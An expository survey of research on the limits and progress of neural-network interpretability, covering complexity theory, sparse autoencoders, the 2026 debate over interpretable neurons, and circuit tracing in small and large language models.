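Rao defines an explanation people can understand as a short one, but some very short programs are baffling. The physicist Stephen Wolfram studied one called Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Starting from one black cell, it produces a pattern whose middle column looks random.

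Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can predict its outcome with much less work than running it. He argues, mostly from experiments with simple programs, that such processes are common. Cryptographers aim for something similar when they design hash functions, which turn any file into a short string of bits. The code for a hash function fits on a few pages, but changing one letter of the file changes about half the bits in the string.

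Irreducibility limits prediction more than it limits explanation. An engineer can run a hash function on a file and follow every step that led to the result, but can't tell which files would give a string of zeros without trying them one after another. If an AI system contained a process like this, people could reconstruct its past decisions but might be unable to rule out a particular future one.

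A long description, however, can be as easy to use as a phone book, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to both length and difficulty. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has 8,320 parameters, but the rule "output the largest number" matches its answers on about 99.92% of inputs. The exceptions, an average of roughly 13,000 among 16.8 million possible inputs, illustrate the gap theorem, because an exact account would have to include them.

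### The cost of finding an explanation

A short explanation can exist and still be very hard to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions. One question is how few facts about an applicant would have to change to reverse a refusal. Fast methods exist for decision trees and for perceptrons, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. For networks with several layers, the problem is NP-complete, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

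Which models are easiest to explain depends on the question. Finding the smallest set of facts that settles a decision, whatever the other facts are, is easy for perceptrons but NP-complete for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to interpret. It is harder still for networks with several layers.

Researchers who look inside networks often search for a *circuit*, the set of connected components that carries out one behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case, and that accepting approximate answers often doesn't help. Some less ambitious questions about circuits can be answered quickly.

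Proofs of this kind usually construct a network that encodes a hard logic puzzle, so that explaining the network would solve the puzzle. Training may never produce a network like that. Solving such puzzles is NP-complete in general, but programs routinely solve industrial ones with millions of variables.

Hard problems also have easy cases. With 100 yes-or-no facts about an applicant, there are about 10³⁰ combinations to test. But if changing five or fewer facts would reverse the refusal, a computer will find the smallest change within 80 million runs of the network, which is feasible if the network is small.

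Worst-case hardness means that no person or AI can be guaranteed to explain every network quickly. It also means that someone could deliberately hide a hard puzzle in a network. It doesn't establish how hard ordinary trained networks are to explain, though they may still be hard.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it works without testing every input. Gross and colleagues used this idea to measure how well they understood 151 of their number-picking networks. They first worked out that a network divides its attention among the four numbers and copies the one that gets the most. A number's share grows about 3.4-fold for every step up in size, so a number five higher than another gets about 480 times as much attention.

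They devised 102 ways to prove a minimum accuracy, which used more or less of this account, and measured a proof's length by the arithmetic operations it required:

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network as three separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
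| The same, with cruder estimates | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Knowing a little about the network's structure made the proof about four million times shorter, while lowering the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points. Each further shortening lowered the guaranteed accuracy much more. Among proofs of similar length, those that described the network more faithfully tended to guarantee higher accuracy.

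The guarantees shrink because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything it leaves out. A network contains many small irregularities that look like noise and mostly cancel out, but a proof must allow for the possibility that they all add up. When the researchers separately simplified each of the matrices that control attention, the errors they had to allow for grew to many times the real ones, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up.

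This experiment is some of the best experimental support for the argument for inevitability, because the network's task can be described in one sentence. But certainty was difficult to reach even though the researchers understood the mechanism well enough to predict nearly every answer. The 70% figure reflects the standard of proof much more than any confusion about what the network does. The networks had only one layer and a toy task, so the experiment can't show how quickly the problem grows in a large model.

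### Explanations for machines

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded this work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes *heuristic explanations* instead. These make an estimate by assuming there is no hidden structure, then revise it when someone points some out. For example, it is extremely difficult to prove that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, but anyone who knows of no pattern can treat the digits as random and estimate a tenth. For the number-picking networks, this approach gave estimates much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs did.

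ARC scores an explanation by adding the bits of surprise in the explanation itself to the bits that remain once someone has it. Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, takes 1 bit to state and reduces the total to about 107. Noticing that the bottom half of the circuit is the opposite of the top half explains everything, for a total of 23 bits. By this measure, a plain list is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

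The Alignment Research Center does not expect people to read the explanations it is looking for. Its *Competing with sampling* says these explanations may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm would use them to estimate, for instance, how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe needs three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Finding a catastrophe by random testing would take around 10¹⁸ trials. An algorithm that knew about the three conditions could estimate each chance separately, with about 3 million trials in total, and multiply the estimates.

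The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. ARC has made progress on networks with random, untrained parameters. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that calculates a network's average output from its parameters, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat random testing across a ten-million-fold range of computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much. It also estimated, to within 30%, some probabilities that were 100 times too small for comparable random testing to detect.

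The method does not yet work on trained networks, which are the ones that matter, because it does not account for patterns created by training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects trained networks to be much harder to handle than random ones. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the whole programme "an ambitious bet". ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

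People have not got far in fully understanding trained networks either. ARC has published a set of them, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to researchers. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, the largest one that ARC's team believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

### Which grades of comprehension the results rule out

Understanding the whole system is the least attainable kind of comprehension. If a network's exact behaviour takes more bits to describe than a person can read in a lifetime, no person can follow all of it. Nobody can measure that number of bits for a real network, but stored facts alone could make it enormous. A model with 200 billion parameters might hold 400 billion bits of facts, which would take about 100 years to read at Suzuki and Wang's rate. An approximate account can be far shorter, as with the number-picking networks.

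Length is much less of an obstacle to collective comprehension, because a thousand people could read those 400 billion bits in about five weeks. They would still have to understand how the parts depend on one another, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure. The theorems also leave open whether people could comprehend the account part by part, because a minimum length for the whole doesn't set a minimum length for any one part.

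The theorems on question-level comprehension show that no fast method can answer every question about every possible network, unless P = NP. Irreducible processes would also put some predictions out of reach. Neither result prevents a group of specialists from finding out why a particular network refused a particular loan. Whether they can do that for a large trained network depends on whether the people who examine its parts can make sense of them.

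## Whether the neurons and features of large networks can be understood

To study a network piece by piece, researchers first have to decide what the pieces are. Neurons are the obvious choice, because each one gives a single number for each token, and anyone with access to the model can find the texts that make the number large. For years, studies of neurons gave discouraging results, and researchers built tools to find other pieces to study instead. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons and found them much easier to interpret than expected, though critics dispute how much the finding shows.

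### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

One neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An investigator who found that a neuron like this had contributed to a loan refusal would learn almost nothing about why the loan was refused.

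Most neurons seemed to be like this. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the startup Goodfire, recalls two results from 2023. Bricken and colleagues scored the interpretability of neurons in their model out of 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

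The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a topic or a grammatical role. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the idea with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who looked only at neuron 1 would see it respond to cats and chairs and find no connection. Three neurons form only three pairs, so this scheme gains nothing here, but 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs.

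Overlap causes confusion when several features are active at once. If a text mentions a cat on a chair, all three neurons fire, just as they would for a cat with some bread. Superposition therefore works only if features are *sparse*, meaning each is absent from most texts. Real neurons in these networks also fire to varying degrees, so a feature can be a direction in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a far larger number of nearly perpendicular directions, and features in such directions interfere only slightly.

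If networks work like this, the list of things that one neuron responds to is mostly arbitrary, because many other ways of packing the features into neurons would have worked equally well. Studying neurons one at a time would then fail, no matter how much effort went into it.

But superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains. A network with two neurons and two features can use both neurons for each feature. For example, "cat" might raise the activations of both neurons, while "chair" raises the first neuron's activation and lowers the second's. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the network has as many neurons as features.

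Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to prevent superposition by letting very few neurons fire at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose that a model has a single neuron, which either fires or does not, and that four situations occur equally often, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one of them, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise gives three tokens equal probability. Its average loss is ¾ × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits. If the neuron fires in two of the situations, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and its loss is 1 bit. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires in two unrelated situations.

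### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers accepted superposition and looked for a way to undo it. Their main tool was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large set. A typical one handles a single layer:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the layer's activations. For each token these form a list of numbers, **x**.
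2. The first half of the autoencoder turns **x** into a strength *fᵢ* for every feature *i*. It replaces negative strengths with zero, so most features can be completely inactive on any one token.
3. The second half tries to rebuild the activations. Each feature has a fixed pattern **d**ᵢ across the model's neurons, and the rebuilt list is **x̂** = **b** + Σ *fᵢ***d**ᵢ, where **b** is a list of constants.
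4. Training adjusts both halves to reduce ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*. The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises active features. Raising λ leaves fewer features active on each token but makes the copy worse.

Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find. They work out afterwards what a feature stands for by reading the texts in which it is strongly active.

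Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using activations from 8 billion data points. They tried sets of 512 to 131,072 features and closely studied one set of 4,096. They argue that the typical feature in that set is interpretable, and they found several that match no single neuron. They took no position on whether the model is really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

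In 2024 Anthropic identified millions of features in Claude Sonnet, then its mid-sized model. According to *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, these features responded to their subjects in different languages, and in images as well as text. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge lay close to features for other things in San Francisco and California. Researchers could change Claude's answers by amplifying or suppressing a feature. In July 2024 Chris Olah of Anthropic wrote on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem, but that researchers had since made very significant progress on it.

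The autoencoders' copies of the activations were poor, though. To test an autoencoder, researchers can feed its output back into the model in place of the real activations and see how much worse the predictions get. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that even with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. That estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and studying a whole computation would take several.

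Bushnaq thought few people outside the field realised this, because nearly all papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the lower the loss, the more computing power each further improvement takes. Leo Gao, who has trained large autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed, but added that researchers should measure how well they can explain when each feature is active, as well as the quality of the copy.

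The features describe an inexact copy that may miss many rare cases, which weakens any claim to have explained the model. Autoencoders have also been disappointing as practical tools. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts of Stanford University cites their results on AxBench, a benchmark for methods of detecting and controlling concepts in language models, where even simple alternatives did better.

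### Cammarata's case for neurons

At the start of 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues still described polysemanticity in *NeuronScope* as widespread and as a fundamental challenge to interpreting neurons. On 15 October, Cammarata challenged that view in an essay arguing that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence that convinced them of it.

Much of that evidence came from Inception v1. Its neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In a second famous example, the network seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata, who found this example with Olah in 2019, now reports that no later layer reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example.

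Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret, and Cammarata blames the network's design. He retrained it with ordinary, more recent improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them largely understandable at every size. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. This comparison is a good test of superposition, which predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated things.

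Other studies of vision models conflict with this. In 2023 Roland Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to interpret units in nine vision models and found that neither larger models nor larger training sets made this easier. The newest models seemed, if anything, harder to interpret than Inception v1. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with certain combinations of those neurons. The combinations gave more complete explanations, and people found them easier to understand. AlexNet predates the improvements that Cammarata credits, but most of the models in Zimmermann's study are newer than Inception v1, so the age of the models does not explain the disagreement.

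Neurons in most current language models can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. Cammarata counts these two *poles* separately, since each can respond to different things. He estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

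Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle in what neurons respond to to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron that responds to one pattern comes to respond to related ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letter pair "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", in which that pair never occurs. Anyone who saw the neuron only after training might think these responses were unrelated.

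The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress, because the two figures come from different models and use different standards. The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so a researcher who includes weak activations will count more jobs for it than one who ignores them. Cammarata acknowledges this and puts little weight on the exact number, which he included because early readers wanted at least a rough one.

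### Testing descriptions of neurons

In November, Goodfire published more systematic results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another Alibaba model. It is a *mixture-of-experts model*, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts". In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

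A neuron therefore has most of its influence when its activation is extreme, so the researchers focused on those moments. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted each neuron's activity into groups that they call *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that far outweighed the others in its effects, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

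AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues gave these descriptions to a second AI model, the judge, and tested what it could do with them:

- *Detection.* The judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was with random text.
- *Simulation.* The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put the judge's token-by-token guesses in its place. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
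- *Writing.* From the descriptions, the AI wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Even a vague description can pass the detection test. If a neuron responds to Colorado, a judge given the description "American states" would still score well, because few random passages mention any state. Simulation is more demanding because the judge has to get the strength of each activation right. Success at writing is stronger evidence for a description, since a wrong one would give no useful hint about what to write.

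All these results depend on the texts that the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks Goodfire what those texts contained, because the main reason to look inside a model is to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests trying nonsense text, invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. It also proposes that an explanation should tell people more about the model's behaviour than they could learn by reading the prompt.

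The objection is serious for rare cases. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. If the texts used to produce a description don't mention tornadoes, the description will omit that mode, and a test on similar texts will not reveal the omission.

### Evidence from other groups

Goodfire also has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with the company about an acquisition or a partnership, and that in those talks Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This financial stake makes results from other groups more valuable, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

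One such result, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), predates Cammarata's essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". They estimated how much each neuron affected this choice, kept those with the largest effects and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice. With about 200, the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before, and removing those 200 eliminated nearly all of the preference. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons.

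Earlier researchers had concluded that neurons were worse than features, partly because they measured the output of a layer, after a final step had mixed the activations of all its neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before that step, they needed about a hundredth as many units. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect removed the remaining difference between neurons and features.

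*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. Each neuron adds one fixed pattern to a running total that passes from layer to layer, and its activation sets only the pattern's strength and sign. Shone and Dunlap read these patterns with the J-lens, a technique for finding which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

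One of their examples is a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" in two very different contexts: a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what makes it fire, but what it adds shows a single function. An existing automated description of the neuron does not mention John.

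The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%, because an investigator who knows that a neuron adds "John" still has to find out when it does so. The J-lens is also imperfect. It averages measurements from many positions in a text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy measurements from some positions corrupt the average.

Shone and Dunlap also studied how the model recalls facts. Researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so recalling a fact rarely depends on a single neuron. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people can still make sense of them.

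Neurons have proved useful in practice too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than programs trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model.

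Several prominent researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Potts called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that humans understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

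Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible because they measure different things. A person can know what almost every word in a contract means and still not know what the contract requires. Cammarata agrees that the findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much depends on combinations of neurons.

### How many neurons a model uses at once

Even if every neuron had a clear description, someone would still have to read the descriptions, and larger models use more neurons at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons models use at once, using 23 publicly downloadable models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group measured how many of the most strongly activated neurons each model had to keep on each token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%, as in Goodfire's experiment.

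In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. That fits an earlier finding by Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, that larger models leave more of their neurons permanently inactive. But the largest Gemma 3 model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rises steeply:

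- Smallest model: 37.9% of about 37,000 neurons ≈ 14,000
- Largest model: 21.5% of about 1.33 million neurons ≈ 286,000

Reading 286,000 descriptions at five seconds each would take 1.43 million seconds, or about 400 hours. That is ten weeks of full-time work to cover a single token. The smallest model would take about 19 hours. The number of neurons rose with size in all four families of *dense* models, which run every neuron on every token:

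| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed | Reading time, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 397 hours |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 260 hours |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 146 hours |
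| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 236 hours |

The number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters in every family, but the rate varies a lot. If each family follows a power law between its smallest and largest models, a tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the neurons needed by about 4.5 in Gemma 3 and by about 1.8 in Granite. This range is too wide for a confident forecast about models with trillions of parameters.

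Part of the growth may also come from how it was measured. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a stricter limit for them. The loss can rise by 0.087 bits in a model with a loss of 3 bits, but by only 0.058 bits in a model with a loss of 2 bits. Ranking neurons by the strength of their activations is also crude, since a strong activation can have little effect on the prediction.

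inneratom-ai also questions how far Goodfire's 7.8% can stand for a whole model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one expert that runs on every token, and Goodfire left that expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons that Goodfire kept came to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together brought the share needed down to 12%.

Splitting a model into experts can also make its neurons look more specialised than they are. If an expert receives only legal text, its neurons will respond most strongly to a few legal words, however they would respond to other text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard statistical method instead of the model's own routing, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token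 is. It plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

Accounting for nearly everything that affects the model's next token would take the full 400 hours, but most questions are narrower. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for choosing between "has" and "have" would take about 17 minutes to read. Explaining why a model refused a loan is harder than explaining why it chose a plural verb, and probably involves more neurons, but not necessarily all 286,000. A hundred people could also share the 400 hours and finish in an afternoon. Each would then know what about 2,860 neurons respond to, but they would still have to work out how the neurons act on one another.

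## From understood parts to an understood whole

Researchers have worked out almost completely how the neurons of a few tiny networks act together to produce an answer. The best known of these networks does a kind of addition.

### A network that adds by turning a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained networks to add modulo 113. This is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 60 + 70 wraps around to 17. The network they studied most closely is a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, a small version of the design behind today's language models. It saw about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums during training and eventually got nearly all the others right too.

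The network's method looks nothing like school arithmetic. It turns numbers into angles, as if each number moved the hand of a dial:

1. *Turn each number into an angle.* At what the researchers call frequency 14, each unit moves the hand 14/113 of a full turn. The number 60 moves it 840/113 turns, which is seven full turns and 49/113 of another. The number 70 leaves it at 76/113. The network represents each position by the sine and cosine of its angle.
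2. *Add the angles.* 49 + 76 = 125, which is one full turn and 12/113 of another. Since the network has only sines and cosines to work with, it uses the school formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching one for sines.
3. *Score every possible answer.* Each number from 0 to 112 has its own position on the dial, and its score is the cosine of the angle between that position and the hand. The number 17 also sits at 12/113, so it scores 1, the maximum.
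4. *Repeat at other frequencies and add up the scores.* At frequency 14 the wrong answer 25 sits right beside the hand and scores 0.998. But the network also uses frequencies 35, 41, 42 and 52, where 25 scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. With equal weights, 25 gets a total of about 1.4 and 17 gets 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas based on the account, accuracy did not change. A sum of waves at the five frequencies reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's outputs and had a lower loss than the network.

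The task made this unusually easy. The researchers could run every possible input, and the network had only one job. Modular addition repeats in a regular way, so a standard tool for splitting signals into waves can detect the pattern. Training had also simplified the network. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised the sums it was shown. It then built the dial method alongside the memorised answers, and began to shed those answers only after about 9,400 passes. It shed them because of *weight decay*, a steady pressure towards smaller parameters, which favours one compact method over thousands of stored answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never got past memorising. Weight decay could not simplify a language model's store of unrelated facts in this way, because no compact method could replace them.

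The analysis took a lot of manual work, and its details don't carry over to every network that does the same sums. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later studies in which different training settings produced different circuits. One-layer networks without attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) used all 56 available frequencies instead of five. The paper proposes one more abstract algorithm behind all these circuits, so a less detailed description may apply to more networks.

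### Tracing one answer in a large model

In a model that does many jobs, researchers usually trace one answer at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way to do this with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps between a prompt and the next token. They and their colleagues at Anthropic used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the time the company's lightweight model:

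1. They train a substitute for the model's neurons, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it works with features, 30 million of them in this case. But it learns to reproduce what each layer of neurons outputs, and one feature can contribute to every later layer.
2. They run the model on a prompt and record the substitute's errors, which they add back as "error nodes" so that the totals match. They also record how much attention each token pays to earlier ones, and hold these amounts fixed.
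3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is *aₛ* × *w*, where *aₛ* is the activation of *s* and *w* is the strength of the connection. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. They remove the nodes and connections that matter least. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
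5. They group related features by hand, and test the resulting story by changing those features in the real model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly added "Austin". Haiku could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes.

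The tests on the real model supported this. Suppressing the Dallas features made Haiku name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it continue with something other than a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had achieved question-level comprehension for this one answer.

The method can also reveal things nobody expected. Lindsey and colleagues thought Haiku would improvise its rhymes at the end of a line. But in about half the poems they examined, features for possible rhyming words were active before the line began. In one couplet, suppressing the features for "rabbit" led Haiku to rewrite the whole line so that it ended naturally in "habit".

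The researchers chose these examples from their successes. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those accounts capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many of the failures come from attention, because a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For example, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this choice to a feature marking B as the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

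Error nodes cause other failures. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features. Haiku's features for being unable to answer are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. If a familiar name wrongly suppresses them and the model makes up an answer, the graph will not contain the cause.

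Even a complete graph would describe the substitute, which may work differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change in a smaller, 18-layer model and in its substitute. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences compounded over further layers.

Later work has dealt with some of these problems. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to attention by breaking down the attention from one token to another into contributions from pairs of features. An open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, lets outside researchers build and test graphs on other models. Graphs can also use the model's own neurons instead of the substitute's features, as in the Stanford and Transluce study of verb agreement. This avoids the substitute's errors, but a graph may then need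 many more nodes.

### Why complete accounts stall

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. About a hundred features are active on each token in the substitute model, so a ten-token prompt involves around 1,000 features and half a million possible pairs. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. With neurons instead of features, the 286,000 that Google's largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would form about 41 billion pairs. Many of those pairs don't interact, but someone has to find out which ones do.

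Small contributions also add up. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one made-up acronym to different sizes and scored its completeness, meaning how much of the input to the important nodes came from features still in the graph:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 58% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 236 | 87% |

The first 27 nodes account for more than half of the total, and the last 99 add only four percentage points. A short description of the main path can therefore be accurate but still omit much of the computation, which is spread across many minor nodes. Experiments can underestimate the effect of those nodes because of *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch one part off.

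A graph also covers only one token of one answer. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced user can usually get the overall picture of a graph in one to two hours. At that rate, tracing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take six months to a year of full-time work, and the result might not apply to the next prompt. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The substitute's connections don't depend on the prompt, so they could in principle give a general account, but most of the attempts to read them directly ran into spurious connections between unrelated features.

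Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". This is good evidence that people cannot understand the whole model with present methods. It is weaker evidence that they cannot answer particular questions about it, because the Dallas experiment settled one without such a graph.

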